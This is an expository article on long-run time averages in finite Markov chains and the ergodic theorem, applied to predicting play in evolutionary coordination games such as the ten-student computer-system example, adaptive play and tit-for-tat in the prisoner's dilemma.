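# Long-run time averages in finite Markov chains and their use in predicting play in games

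## Repeated play as a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a random process that moves from state to state with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Simple models of queues and of board games such as snakes and ladders are Markov chains. If a chain has finitely many states and can get from every state to every other, the share of time it spends in each state converges to a fixed value that does not depend on where it started. This result from probability theory is much older than its use in the study of games.

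Game theory studies situations in which what one person gets depends on what others do. It is usually used to predict a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which nobody gains by departing alone. Many games have several. For example, people who meet on a narrow road can all keep left or all keep right, and either custom holds once most people follow it. Evolutionary game theory tries to improve on this prediction by studying how play develops when members of a population meet repeatedly and adjust their choices by simple rules. The idea goes back to John Nash. *Population Games* (Blume, 1995) quotes a passage of Nash's doctoral thesis in which the players need not know the structure of the game or reason their way through it, but only learn from experience which strategies do well.

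If players adjust their behavior partly at random, and the probabilities for the next round depend only on the current state of play, then repeated play is a Markov chain. The long-run share of time the chain spends in each state is a forecast of how often a population will follow each custom.

### Ten students and two computer systems

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, have an example that makes this concrete. Ten students live in a dormitory, and each uses one of two computer systems. They meet in random pairs to work together, and the work pays only if their systems match. A student's payoff from one meeting is:

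| | Partner uses system 1 | Partner uses system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Student uses system 1** | 2 | 0 |
| **Student uses system 2** | 0 | 1 |

Everyone using system 1 is a Nash equilibrium, and so is everyone using system 2. The students would all be better off on system 1, but a student who switches alone from system 2 has nobody to work with.

Suppose z of the ten students used system 1 last period, and everyone expects the same mix again. System 1 then promises 2z/10 per meeting and system 2 promises (10 − z)/10. System 1 is better when 2z is greater than 10 − z, which means z greater than 3⅓. So system 1 is the best reply once four or more students use it, and system 2 is the best reply when three or fewer do. (Strictly speaking, students never meet themselves. Leaving a student's own machine out of the count produces ties at three and four users, but the border stays where it is if an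 indifferent student keeps the machine they have.)

Now suppose every student plays the best reply to last period's count, with no slips. If four or more of the ten students start on system 1, all ten use it in every later period; otherwise, all ten use system 2. The seven starting counts from four to ten and the four from zero to three are the basins of attraction of these two resting points.

The starting count therefore determines which equilibrium play reaches, and a forecaster who does not know it can't choose between the two. This is still true if only one student at a time reconsiders. The count then moves gradually towards ten or zero instead of jumping there, but the border is still between three and four. Sandholm (1998), in *History Independent Prediction in Evolutionary Game Theory*, uses the same payoffs in a large population and finds the border at one third of the players,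 for the same reason.

There can also be more resting points than the payoff table suggests. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) has two groups of players who weigh risk differently and so switch at different thresholds. In the dormitory, for example, five students might switch to system 1 once three people use it, and the other five only once seven do. A five-five split with each group on its own system would then persist, because each group prefers its current choice.

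### Mistakes, and who put them there

Now suppose that each student works out the best reply but, with probability 0.1 and independently of the others, ends up with the other system. Game theorists call such a slip a mistake or a mutation, and its probability is the noise level, written ε. Sandholm writes that a mistake could represent an experiment, an error of judgment, or a newcomer who doesn't know the local custom. In Sandholm's later lecture notes, *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, a player who mutates instead picks a strategy at random, which in a two-strategy game gives the best reply half the time. A mutation rate of 0.2 there is therefore equivalent to a flip probability of 0.1 here.

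If one student slips, the others keep following the custom, and the student returns to it next period. But if enough students slip in the same period, the number following the custom crosses the threshold at which everyone's best reply changes. However unlikely this is in any one period, it eventually happens, so neither custom is permanent.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young brought this idea into evolutionary game theory with *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (1990), published in a population biology journal. The paper starts from the evolutionarily stable strategy, biologists' term for a strategy that can repel a small invasion by mutants once it is common. Foster and Young argued that this concept fails to capture long-run stability in a system disturbed by chance, and they defined a kind of stability that does. Their noise, like that of Drew Fudenberg and Christopher Harris in 1992,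 acts on the population as a whole. According to Blume, David Canning put noise into each person's decision in 1992, and Blume, Kandori and colleagues, and Young did so in 1993.

Kandori and colleagues found that allowing mutations in every period drastically reduces the set of equilibria. In a symmetric game with two strategies and two strict equilibria, a large population ends up, in the long run, at the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one whose strategy is the best reply to an opponent who is equally likely to play either strategy. They add that if both strategies have the same worst payoff, the equilibrium selected is the one that pays everyone more. The dormitory fits this case because a student's worst payoff is 0 with either system.

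Young had circulated a related model in 1991. In it, a few players at a time, drawn from a large population, respond to a sample of what earlier players did. If no one makes mistakes, play in coordination games settles on one equilibrium, which Young calls a convention. Mistakes occasionally move society from one convention to another, and some conventions are more probable than others.

Game theorists had already used mistakes to rule out equilibria that would collapse if players allowed for them. Blume points out that in that earlier work players only considered the possibility of mistakes, whereas in these models mistakes actually happen and move the population from one state to another.

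### The vocabulary, in the dormitory

The *state* describes everything that affects the next step. In the dormitory, only the number of students who used system 1 last period matters, not which students they were, so there are eleven states, 0 to 10. If students instead replied to a sample of the last five periods, the state would have to include all five counts. In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026), the state consists of the players' beliefs and policies. Each learning epoch restarts the game, and beliefs determine policies, so the next state depends on the past only through the current one.

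The *transition matrix*, P, lists the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step. For the dormitory it is an eleven-by-eleven matrix with only two distinct rows. From any count of four or more, all ten students aim for system 1, and the next count is ten minus the number of slips. From any count of three or fewer, they all aim for system 2, and the next count is the number of slips. The probability of going from 4 users to 10 is therefore 0.9 to the tenth power, about 35%. The probability of going from 3 users to 10 is one in ten billion, because all ten students would have to slip at once.

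A chain is *irreducible* if it can get from every state to every other in some number of steps. The dormitory with mistakes can do this in a single step, however small the chance, because everyone could make an error in the same period. The same is true of the model of how societies settle on rules in Young (1996), *Social Coordination and Social Change*. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) also relies on irreducibility. Its players choose every action with positive probability, whatever the payoffs, so the chain has a single long-run distribution.

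Without mistakes, the dormitory's chain is not irreducible. It has two *closed classes*, sets of states that can all reach one another and that the chain cannot leave. Each is a single state, 0 users or 10 users. A finite chain ends up in some closed class with probability one, so play without mistakes eventually settles in one of these two states.

A closed class may contain many states, though. Blume gives a game in which row players and column players keep switching between two pairs of strategies, because whatever suits one side makes the other want to change. A third pair of strategies is an equilibrium, where neither side wants to change. If nobody is using that third pair, nobody ever adopts it, and play moves among the other states forever. If the model allows players to make mistakes, the closed classes merge into one that contains every state.

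The *period* of a state is the greatest common divisor of the possible return times to it. A chain whose states all have period 1 is *aperiodic*. The dormitory chain with 10% mistakes is aperiodic because the count can stay the same from one step to the next. If the flip probability is 1 instead, every student always ends up with the system they did not want, so the count goes from 10 users to 0 and then back to 10. The states 0 and 10 now form one closed class, and each has period 2 because the chain can return to it only after an even number of steps.

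Last comes the *invariant distribution*, π, which some writers call the stationary distribution. It assigns a probability to each state in such a way that one step of the chain leaves the probabilities unchanged:

π P = π

For a single state j, the equation requires the sum over all states i of π(i)P(i, j) to equal π(j). If a very large number of dormitories are spread over the eleven states in the proportions π, many of them will have moved after one more period, but the proportions will be the same. An irreducible finite chain has exactly one such distribution. The noise-free dormitory has infinitely many, because any mixture of dormitories stuck at 0 and dormitories stuck at 10 stays as it is, so its long-run averages depend on where it starts. Levin and Peres cover the general theory in the opening chapter of a standard textbook, *Markov Chains and Mixing Times*.

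### Reducing the dormitory to two states

A forecaster usually cares about which system prevails and rarely about whether nine or ten students use system 1. It therefore helps to group states into *regions*, sets of states that are equivalent for the forecast. The two basins of attraction are natural regions here. Counts from four to ten form the system 1 region, and counts from zero to three form the system 2 region. All rows of P within a region are identical, so the probabilities for the next period depend only on the current region, and the two regions themselves form a Markov chain.

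To leave the system 1 region, the dormitory must go from ten students aiming for system 1 to at most three using it. At least seven of the ten have to slip in the same period. Write p for the chance of this. The number of slips follows a binomial distribution with ten trials and probability 0.1, so

p = Pr(Bin(10, 0.1) ≥ 7) = 0.0000091.

Nearly all of that comes from the case of exactly seven slips: 120 ways to choose the seven, times 0.1 to the seventh power, times 0.9 cubed, makes 0.0000087. To leave the system 2 region, only four students need to slip. Write p′ for the chance of that:

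p′ = Pr(Bin(10, 0.1) ≥ 4) = 0.0128.

The transition matrix of the two-state chain is then:

| | To system 1 region | To system 2 region |
|---|---|---|
| **From system 1 region** | 1 − p = 0.9999909 | p = 0.0000091 |
| **From system 2 region** | p′ = 0.0128 | 1 − p′ = 0.9872 |

Write π₁ and π₂ for the invariant probabilities of the two regions. The condition π P = π gives, for the system 1 region,

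π₁(1 − p) + π₂p′ = π₁,

which simplifies to π₁p = π₂p′. The left side is the flow out of system 1, the right side is the flow into it, and in the invariant distribution they cancel. Since π₁ and π₂ add up to 1,

π = (p′/(p + p′), p/(p + p′)).

With the numbers above, π₂ is about 0.00071, so the dormitory is in the system 2 region about 0.071% of the time and in the system 1 region the remaining 99.93%. Sandholm derives the same formula for a population of any size, and for ten players with a border at one third it has the same binomial sums used here.

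The result depends only on the ratio of p′ to p, which is about 1,400 to 1 entirely because leaving system 1 takes three extra slips. The payoffs affect the result only through the position of the border. If a match on system 1 paid 2.2 instead of 2, the border would still lie between three and four users, and π would be unchanged.

The 99.93% is a share of periods, not of students. Even when system 1 is established, one student in ten slips in a typical period, so on average about nine students use it. The share also depends on the region chosen. It falls to 99.77% if the region is a majority of six or more students using system 1, because in a few periods several slips bring the count down to four or five without switching the dormitory away from system 1.

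### What the invariant distribution can be used to claim

Sandholm's lecture notes separate two uses of π, and the difference matters for anyone who wants to test a forecast.

A dormitory's *occupation fraction* at date T is the share of periods up to T that it has spent in the system 2 region. The ergodic theorem implies that, as T grows, this fraction approaches 0.071% *almost surely*, which means with probability one, whether the dormitory began on system 1 or system 2. In a million periods, the dormitory would spend, on average, about 700 on system 2. Sandholm calls this the ex post view because it describes a history that has already happened.

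If a million separate dormitories each had their own students and their own mistakes, about 700 of them would be in the system 2 region on a given distant date, even if all million had started there. This is the ex ante view, which gives the probable position of a single dormitory far in the future, before anyone knows which mistakes will occur.

Neither claim is a forecast for the next period. If the students are using system 2 today, that forecast comes from the second row of the matrix, which gives a 98.7% chance that system 2 still has the upper hand. The 0.071% applies only after enough time has passed for the starting point to stop mattering, and π alone doesn't show how long that takes. In large populations it can take extremely long.

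The ex post claim can also hold when the forecast for a distant date fails. In the dormitory where every student always slips, the count alternates between 10 and 0, and the invariant distribution puts one half on each. Over a long history, the dormitory does spend half its periods at each count, as the ex post claim predicts. But a million such dormitories that all start at 10 will all be at 10 on every even date and at 0 on every odd date, however distant. Irreducibility is enough for the time shares to match the invariant distribution in the long run, but the forecast also requires the chain to be aperiodic.

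## The ergodic theorem and why the starting point drops out

The calculation that the dormitory spends 0.071% of its time on system 2 relies on the ergodic theorem for Markov chains. Mathematicians use "ergodic" to describe results about long-run proportions of time. In *Finite Markov Chains and Monte-Carlo Methods*, Pal and Mesikepp (2025) prove the theorem for every irreducible chain with finitely many states.

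Let X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on be the states of such a chain in successive periods, and let π be its invariant distribution. Whatever the starting state, the occupation fraction of each state x converges almost surely to π(x):

(number of periods t < T with Xₜ = x) / T → π(x) as T → ∞.

The same goes for the time average of any function f that attaches a number to each state:

(1/T) Σ f(Xₜ) → Σ π(x) f(x).

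The sum on the left runs over the periods from 0 to T − 1 of a single history, and the sum on the right runs over the states. If f is the number of students on system 1, for example, the left side is the average number of users over the dormitory's history. The next count averages nine users when the current count is in the system 1 region and one user when it is in the system 2 region, so the long-run average is 0.99929 × 9 + 0.00071 × 1, or about 8.994 users.

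Proving the statement for occupation fractions is enough, because the time average of f is the sum over all states x of f(x) times the occupation fraction of x, and a finite sum of convergent terms converges.

The words "almost surely" allow for exceptions. Suppose the dormitory starts with ten users of system 1 and nobody ever slips. The count then stays at ten, and the share of time in the system 2 region is 0 instead of 0.071%. This can continue for any finite number of periods, but the chance of no slips in n periods is 0.9 to the power 10n, which is below one in a billion by the twentieth period. According to the theorem, the exceptional histories together have probability zero.

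The result resembles the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent draws from one distribution converges to the distribution's mean. The dormitory's states are far from independent, since a dormitory on system 1 this period is almost certainly on system 1 the next. Pal and Mesikepp mention that Andrei Markov, after whom these chains are named, studied them partly because he wanted a law of large numbers for dependent variables. The standard proof cuts the dependent history into independent pieces.

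### Reaching a common state

Any state r can serve as a reference. In the dormitory, we use the state with ten users of system 1. The chain reaches r in finite time with probability one, wherever it starts.

To see why, note that an irreducible chain has some path to r from every state. There are only finitely many states, so some number of steps m is long enough for all these paths, and there is a smallest chance δ, greater than zero, of reaching r within m steps. The chance of missing r during the first m steps is therefore at most 1 − δ. If the chain does miss r, it is in some other state, and the same bound applies to the next m steps. Repeating this k times gives

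Pr(no visit to r in the first k × m steps) ≤ (1 − δ)^k.

The right side shrinks to zero geometrically, so the chance of never reaching r is zero. The average wait is also finite, because it is at most m(1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + …) = m/δ.

The bound can be very loose. In the dormitory, the worst starting counts are zero to three. With m = 1, all ten students have to slip at once, so δ is one in ten billion and the bound on the average wait is ten billion periods. With m = 2, at least four students can slip in one period (probability 0.0128) and nobody in the next (0.349), so δ is about 0.0045 and the bound is about 450 periods. The true average is about 81 periods, with 78 to leave the system 2 region and three more until a period without slips. The proof only needs a finite bound, so either bound works.

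The argument requires a finite number of states, because with infinitely many there may be no smallest chance δ above zero. The lecture notes *Long-term behaviour of Markov chains* give the example of a walker on the integers who steps left or right on a coin flip. The share of time this walker spends at any given point goes to zero.

Let τ be the first period in which the chain is at r. The starting state affects the occupation fractions only through the periods before τ, because from τ onwards the chain behaves as if it had started at r. These τ periods make up a share τ/T of the history, which goes to zero as T grows without limit because τ is finite. A dormitory that starts with no users of system 1 takes 81 periods on average to reach ten users. Those 81 periods are 0.008% of the first million and 0.000008% of the first billion.

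### Cutting the history into cycles

From τ onwards, a cycle is the stretch from one visit to r until the next. The cycles are independent and have the same distribution because the chain has the same prospects each time it is at r. Proving this takes more than the Markov property at a fixed date, such as period 50, since the chain returns to r at random dates.

*The Law of Large numbers for Markov chains*, another set of lecture notes, contains the missing step, which probabilists call the strong Markov property. The Markov property still holds at a random date if an observer can tell from the history so far that the date has arrived. A return to r qualifies because whether it falls on period n depends only on the first n periods. The ordinary Markov property therefore applies for each n, and adding up over all n gives the result for the random date. The property can fail at dates that depend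 on the future, such as the last period before the dormitory first leaves the system 1 region. The dormitory is then certain to be in the system 2 region in the next period, although the chance of that under the transition matrix is 0.0000091.

Let L₁, L₂ and so on be the lengths of the cycles, and let V₁, V₂ and so on be the numbers of visits to a state x during them. The lengths are independent draws from one distribution, whose mean μ(r) is the mean return time to r. By the geometric bound, this mean is finite. The visits are also independent draws from one distribution, with a mean that we can write ρ(x). After n complete cycles, the share of time at x is

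(V₁ + … + Vₙ) / (L₁ + … + Lₙ).

If we divide the numerator and denominator of the share by n, then by the ordinary law of large numbers the numerator converges to ρ(x) and the denominator to μ(r), both with probability one. The share therefore converges to ρ(x)/μ(r).

A date T will usually fall in the middle of a cycle. If n cycles are complete by then, the number of visits to x is at least V₁ + … + Vₙ and at most V₁ + … + Vₙ₊₁. The time elapsed since τ lies between L₁ + … + Lₙ and L₁ + … + Lₙ₊₁. The share of time at x therefore lies between

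(V₁ + … + Vₙ) / (L₁ + … + Lₙ₊₁) and (V₁ + … + Vₙ₊₁) / (L₁ + … + Lₙ).

The effect of one extra cycle on the average vanishes as the number of cycles grows, so both bounds converge to ρ(x)/μ(r). The share lies between them, so it converges to the same limit.

In the two-region version of the dormitory, with the system 1 region as the reference, nearly every cycle lasts one period because the dormitory is still on system 1 in the next period. With probability 0.0000091 it crosses to system 2 instead and stays there for an average of 1/0.0128, or about 78, periods. The average cycle therefore contains about 0.00071 periods on system 2 and lasts about 1.00071 periods. Dividing the first number by the second gives system 2 a long-run share of 0.071% of periods, the same figure that came from setting the flow out of system 1 equal to the flow into it.

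### The limit is the invariant distribution

The limit ρ(x)/μ(r) is a ratio of two averages, and it remains to show that these ratios solve π P = π. Count the visits in a cycle so that the final arrival at r is included and the starting visit is not. Every visit to a state j then comes one step after a visit to some state i. Whenever the chain is at i and the cycle is still running, it moves to j with probability P(i, j), because whether the cycle is still running depends only on the past. On average, then,

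ρ(j) = Σ ρ(i) P(i, j), summing over all states i.

(For the states i on the right side, the count includes the starting visit to r and omits the final one. Both are visits to r, so the totals are the same.) Each period of a cycle is spent in exactly one state, so the numbers ρ(x) add up to μ(r). Dividing them by μ(r) gives a probability distribution π that satisfies π P = π. Pal and Mesikepp and the lecture notes *Long-run behaviour* construct the invariant distribution this way. The construction also proves that an irreducible finite chain has an invariant distribution, which the theorem assumes.

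The choice of r was arbitrary, so take r to be x itself. The chain visits x exactly once per cycle, which makes ρ(x) equal to 1, and the share of time at x converges to 1/μ(x). A sequence cannot have two limits. Any other reference state must therefore give the same answer, and

π(x) = 1/μ(x).

The long-run share of time the chain spends in state x, π(x), is one divided by the mean return time to x. Since the mean return times are finite, every π(x) is greater than zero.

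The theorem implies that π is the only invariant distribution. Suppose that π′ is also invariant, and choose the starting state at random according to π′. The chain is then at x with probability π′(x) in every period, so the expected share of time at x is π′(x) for every T. But the share converges to 1/μ(x) from every starting state. Because the share never exceeds one, its expectation converges to the same limit, a step that the MIT lecture notes *Markov chains II. Mean recurrence times* also use. So π′(x) = 1/μ(x) = π(x) for every x.

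The return-time formula also has a proof that doesn't use the law of large numbers. If the chain starts from π, the chance that its last visit to x before or at period n took place exactly k periods earlier is π(x) times the chance that a return to x takes more than k periods. Summing over all possible k gives the chance that the chain has visited x by period n, which approaches one as n grows. The chances that a return takes more than k periods add up to the mean return time μ(x), so π(x)μ(x) = 1.

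In the dormitory, the system 2 region has a mean return time of 1/0.00071, or about 1,400 periods, but visits to system 2 are not spaced at roughly that interval. If the dormitory is on system 2, there is a 98.7% chance that it is still there one period later, which counts as a return after one period. In the other 1.3% of cases the students have switched to system 1, and they take about 110,000 periods on average to come back. Pal and Mesikepp work out the distribution of return times for a general two-state chain, and it has this lopsided form whenever both regions are hard to leave.

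### Starting from π

Kandori, Mailath and Rob deal with the starting state differently, in a footnote. They first draw it at random from the distribution π. The process is then stationary, meaning that the probabilities of what happens over any stretch of periods do not depend on when the stretch begins.

In 1931 George Birkhoff proved a general ergodic theorem, which implies that time averages of a stationary process converge with probability one. If the process is also ergodic, they converge to the ordinary mean, which here is the average under π. A stationary process is ergodic if every event that doesn't depend on where one starts counting periods has probability zero or one. "The dormitory uses system 2 infinitely often" is an event of this kind.

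An irreducible finite chain that starts from its stationary distribution π is ergodic, meaning that every shift-invariant event (one whose occurrence doesn't change when the first step of the path is dropped) has probability zero or one. For any such event A, the chance of A given the history so far depends only on the current state. By Lévy's zero–one law, as the history gets longer, this chance almost surely converges to one if A happens and to zero if it doesn't. Because the chain keeps returning to every state, the chance can converge only if it is the same at all of them, so it must be zero or one everywhere.

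So if the chain starts from π, the set N of histories on which the time averages fail to converge to the right value has probability zero. Now split this probability up by starting state:

0 = Pr(N, starting from π) = Σ π(x) × Pr(N, starting from x).

None of the terms in the sum is negative, so each is zero. Since every π(x) is positive, Pr(N, starting from x) is zero for every x. The averages therefore converge with probability one from any fixed starting state.

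The rarest state in the dormitory, three users of system 1, has a π of about 0.00005, or one period in 20,000. If the averages failed to converge to the values given by π even 1% of the time when the chain started in that state, they would fail with probability at least 0.0000005 when the starting state was drawn from π. But the probability of failure with a starting state drawn from π is zero, so the averages cannot fail that often after a start with three users.

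This argument needs every π(x) to be positive. Some chains have states that they eventually leave for good. These states have π(x) = 0, so a set of histories can have probability zero under π and still be likely from one of them. If the chain has only one closed class, the cycle proof still works from these states, because the chain reaches a reference state in that class in finite time. With several closed classes, the limit depends on the starting point through the chance of reaching each class, as *Egodic Theorems for discrete Markov chains* (Halidias, 2017) shows. *Economic Networks* (2022) gives the example of a chain that never moves, so its average is its starting value.

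Birkhoff's theorem is much harder to prove than the law of large numbers, and the footnote's argument gives no formula for π. But for a reader who already knows the theorem, the argument shows in two lines that long-run averages don't depend on the starting point.

### Time shares and the distribution at a given date

A forecast for a single distant date relies on a separate result, often called the limit theorem or convergence theorem. If a finite chain is irreducible and aperiodic, the probability that it is in state x at date t converges to the stationary probability π(x) as t grows, whatever the starting state.

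Without aperiodicity the convergence can fail, as it does in the dormitory whose students always slip. If we leave out the nine counts that the dormitory chain never revisits, it becomes a chain that flips between two states, 0 and 1, which is an example in *Long-term behaviour of Markov chains*. If this chain starts in state 0 with probability 0.8, it is in state 0 with probability 0.8 at every even date and 0.2 at every odd date. But the share of time it spends in state 0 is exactly one half after an even number of periods, and differs from one half by only 1/(2T) after an odd number T.

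The cycle proof requires the cycles to have a finite average length, but it does not require aperiodicity, so the lengths may have a common divisor greater than one. In the flipping chain every cycle has length two, so the proof does not need the law of large numbers.

The usual proof of the limit theorem uses aperiodicity. It compares two copies of the chain, one started from the given state and the other from the stationary distribution π, so the second copy has distribution π at every date. The copies move independently until they are in the same state at the same date, and from then on the first follows the second. The probabilities for the first copy at date t therefore differ from π by at most the chance that the copies haven't met by date t. This chance goes to zero only if the copies meet with probability one. Two copies of a chain that switches between two states every period never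 meet if they start in opposite states, but if a chain is irreducible and aperiodic, the pair of copies can get from any pair of states to any other, so they meet with probability one.

Most models with mistakes are aperiodic, as the dormitory is, but the timing of moves can make a model periodic. Suppose two players take turns revising their strategies, one in odd periods and the other in even periods. The state has to include whose turn it is, so every return to a state takes an even number of periods, however often the players make mistakes. The date-t distribution need not converge in such a model, but the time shares do. In Sandholm's lecture notes, revision opportunities come at random moments in continuous time, so there are no odd and even dates, and irreducibility is enough for both the distribution and the time shares to converge.

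Even in a periodic chain, π(x) is approximately the probability of finding the chain in state x at a date chosen at random from the first T periods, when T is large. Halidias points out that this probability is the average of the probabilities for the separate dates, and *Markov chains II. Mean recurrence times* includes a proof that the average converges to π(x) as T grows, whatever the chain's period. A forecaster who doesn't know whether a date is odd or even can therefore use π.

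Many textbooks and lecture notes nevertheless list aperiodicity as a condition for time shares to converge. Berger (1993) states the result for aperiodic irreducible chains. *Ergodic Markov Chains and Stationary Distributions*, an appendix to a game theory textbook, defines an ergodic chain as one that is both irreducible and aperiodic, and gives the convergence of time shares as a consequence of ergodicity. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024), a machine learning paper, attaches the condition to the formula π(x) = 1/μ(x), although the flipping chain satisfies the formula with a return time of two and a share of one half for each state. The same paper's law of large numbers, a few lines later, does not include the condition.

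These statements are all true of the chains they cover. But a reader who takes the extra condition to be necessary might throw away a valid prediction when modelling players who move in turn. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Markov Chains* omits the condition, and *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms* includes a remark that averages converge for any irreducible chain on a finite state space, whatever its period. *Markov chains revisited* (2020) explains why periodicity matters for the distribution at a given date but not for time averages.

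The aperiodicity condition may persist partly because some proofs need it. *Ergodic Theory of Markov and Related Processes* (2007), an online notebook, derives the convergence of time averages from fading correlations. In an aperiodic chain, the correlation between the state now and the state t periods later shrinks geometrically, so distant periods are nearly independent and the average settles. In the flipping chain, this correlation is +1 if t is even and −1 if t is odd, so it never fades. The time average still converges because the positive and negative correlations cancel out.

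### Speed and order

The ergodic theorem gives no rate of convergence. Suppose a chain has two states and leaves each with a probability of one in a billion per period. The theorem applies to this chain just as it does to the dormitory, and by symmetry the invariant distribution is one half on each state. Yet the chance that the chain stays in its starting state for the entire first million periods is about 99.9%.

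The occupation fractions do not determine the order in which the chain visits its states. Pal and Mesikepp compare two walkers on a ring of five points. The first steps clockwise or counterclockwise with equal probability, and the second steps clockwise 80% of the time. In the long run, both spend a fifth of their time at each point, but only the second tends to go around the ring clockwise.

A chain that picked its region afresh in every period, choosing system 2 with probability 0.071%, would spend about 700 periods in a million on system 2, as the dormitory's actual chain does. Those periods would be isolated and scattered over the whole history, whereas in the dormitory they come in about nine episodes that last 78 periods on average. A student who lives there during one of these episodes may never know any other custom.

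We can recover the order by applying the theorem to pairs of successive states. The pairs that can occur form an irreducible chain, and the long-run share of the pair (x, y) is π(x)P(x, y). In the two-region dormitory, the pair "system 1, then system 2" has a share of 0.0000091, which gives the nine episodes per million periods.

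## Setting up the chain and checking that it is irreducible

Before applying the ergodic theorem to a game, the modeller has to represent the game as a Markov chain, choosing states that record enough past play to determine the probabilities of the next state. The modeller then has to check that the chain can get from every state to every other.

### How much the state has to remember

We can test a proposed state by looking for two histories that end in it but give different probabilities for the next period. If such a pair exists, the state leaves out information that affects the next period.

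The head count in the dormitory passes this test because every student replies to last period's count by the same rule. The count can fail if the students form two groups of five, with thresholds of three and seven users for switching to system 1. Suppose one random student reconsiders in each period and system 1 has five users. If those users are the group with the lower threshold, nobody wants to change, but if they come from both groups, some students do. The state therefore has to give the number of users in each group, which makes 6 × 6 = 36 states instead of 11.

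In adaptive play, Peyton Young's model of how conventions form (*The Evolution of Conventions*, 1993), the state is the list of the last m plays in order. Each period, a new person takes each role in the game. Apart from occasional mistakes, each of them looks up s of those m plays and chooses the best reply to what people in the other role did in them. The new play then enters the list and the oldest one drops out.

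The lecture notes *Evolution of Social Conventions* (2011) work through a small example. Two people choose left or right, as drivers do, and each gets one point if their choices match. Both people see all four choices from the last two periods and follow the majority. If the choices are evenly split, each person tosses a coin. We can label a state by the number of people who chose right in each of the two periods. In state 02, for example, nobody chose right two periods ago and both people did last period. Each digit can be 0, 1 or 2, so there are nine states.

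The total number of "right" choices is not enough to describe the state, because states 02 and 20 both have a total of two but lead to different outcomes. In state 02 the two "left" choices are about to drop out of the record, while in state 20 the two "right" choices are. If nobody makes mistakes, the probability that play ends with everyone choosing "right" is 80% from state 02 and 20% from state 20.

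Keeping the order makes the number of states grow quickly. With a record of ten periods, the chain has 3^10 = 59,049 states, or over a million if the record also shows which role made which choice.

Players in a repeated game can also base their moves on their shared history of play. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates (C), which lowers their own payoff and raises the other's by more, or defects (D), which changes neither. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If the players repeat the game and react only to the previous round, the state is that round's outcome: CC, CD, DC or DD, with the first player's move written first. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) uses this four-state chain. If either player reacted to the previous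 two rounds, the chain would need sixteen states.

### Drawing the arrows

Irreducibility depends only on which transitions are possible, so the test does not need the actual probabilities. Draw a dot for each state and an arrow for each transition with a probability above zero. Then pick any state r and check two things:

- every state has a path of arrows to r;
- r has a path of arrows to every state.

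If both hold, the chain can get from any state i to any state j through r, so we don't have to check each of the nine-state chain's 72 ordered pairs of different states. For the first check, we mark r, then mark every state with an arrow into a marked state, and repeat until we find no new states. The second check works the same way but follows the arrows forwards.

If every state can reach r, then every closed class contains r, so there is only one closed class and the long-run share of time spent in each state does not depend on the starting point. If r can also reach every state, then each of these shares is positive.

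Without mistakes, the nine-state chain is not irreducible. The only arrow out of 00 leads back to 00, and the only arrow out of 22 leads back to 22, so neither state can reach the other. A state that the chain can never leave is called a convention. Bokrantz explains in a student essay on adaptive play that a state is a convention exactly when the record consists of m repetitions of one strict equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the only best reply to the others.

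There can also be closed classes that contain no convention. Suppose the record covers one period, in which the row player chose left and the column player chose right. The next row player replies to "right" by choosing right, and the next column player replies to "left" by choosing left, so they fail to coordinate again. Without mistakes, this continues forever. If the record instead covers two periods and each player sees only one of them, the row player may see a period in which the column player chose right, while the column player sees the other period, in which the row player chose right. Both then choose right, and a convention can form.

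This is why Young's players see only part of the record. Many papers assume they see at most half of it. Holdahl and van den Nouweland (2024), in *Minimally incomplete sampling and convergence of adaptive play in 2×2 games*, prove that in two-player, two-strategy coordination games, missing any part of the record is enough for play to converge. Partial sampling does not help in some larger games, where best replies cycle as in Blume's example.

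### How mistakes supply the missing arrows

If every player can choose any strategy by mistake in any state, then any play can follow any record. The players can therefore replace the whole record with any other over m periods, so each state of adaptive play can reach every other in m steps. In the notes' nine-state chain, each person chooses at random 10% of the time, so 5% of choices are mistakes. The chain then has a single invariant distribution, with 40.39% on each of the two conventions and the remaining 19.2% spread over the other seven states.

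In one example from Young's model of social rules, a married couple's property can all belong to the husband, all belong to the wife, or be owned jointly. Without errors, each arrangement is a norm that society never leaves once everybody expects it, so the chain has at least three closed classes and only errors can move it between them.

Mistakes don't have to be possible at every outcome, but for the chain to be irreducible, every outcome must be reachable from every other. Suppose two players start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move, sometimes defecting by accident but never cooperating by accident. The chain can leave mutual cooperation (CC) but not mutual defection (DD), so the players eventually reach DD and stay there, whatever happened in the first round. The chain is therefore not irreducible, and although the long-run shares are still unique, they are zero for the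 other three outcomes.

### Tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift

Copying the other player's last move is a strategy called tit-for-tat. If two tit-for-tat players never err, the next outcome is the last one with the two moves swapped:

CC → CC, CD → DC, DC → CD, DD → DD.

The chain has three closed classes: CC alone, DD alone, and CD together with DC, between which play alternates. Players who start with CC cooperate forever, those who start with DD defect forever, and those who start with CD or DC spend half their rounds in each of these two outcomes.

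Now suppose that each player, independently, makes the opposite of the intended move with probability ε. After CD, for instance, the players intend DC, and they reach CC if only the first player errs. The transition matrix is:

| Last round | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | ε² |
| **CD** | ε(1 − ε) | ε² | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) |
| **DC** | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² | ε² | ε(1 − ε) |
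| **DD** | ε² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² |

If ε is strictly between 0 and 1, every entry is positive, so the chain is irreducible and has exactly one invariant distribution, π. Each column contains the same four terms, which sum to (1 − ε + ε)² = 1. If each outcome has probability ¼ in one round, its probability in the next round is ¼ times its column sum, which is ¼ again. So π gives each outcome probability ¼ for every such ε.

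The long-run shares are the same for every ε strictly between 0 and 1, although the pair takes far longer to approach them with one error in a billion moves than with one in three. At ε = 0 the shares depend on the first round. The same is true at ε = 1, because CD and DC each repeat forever while CC and DD alternate.

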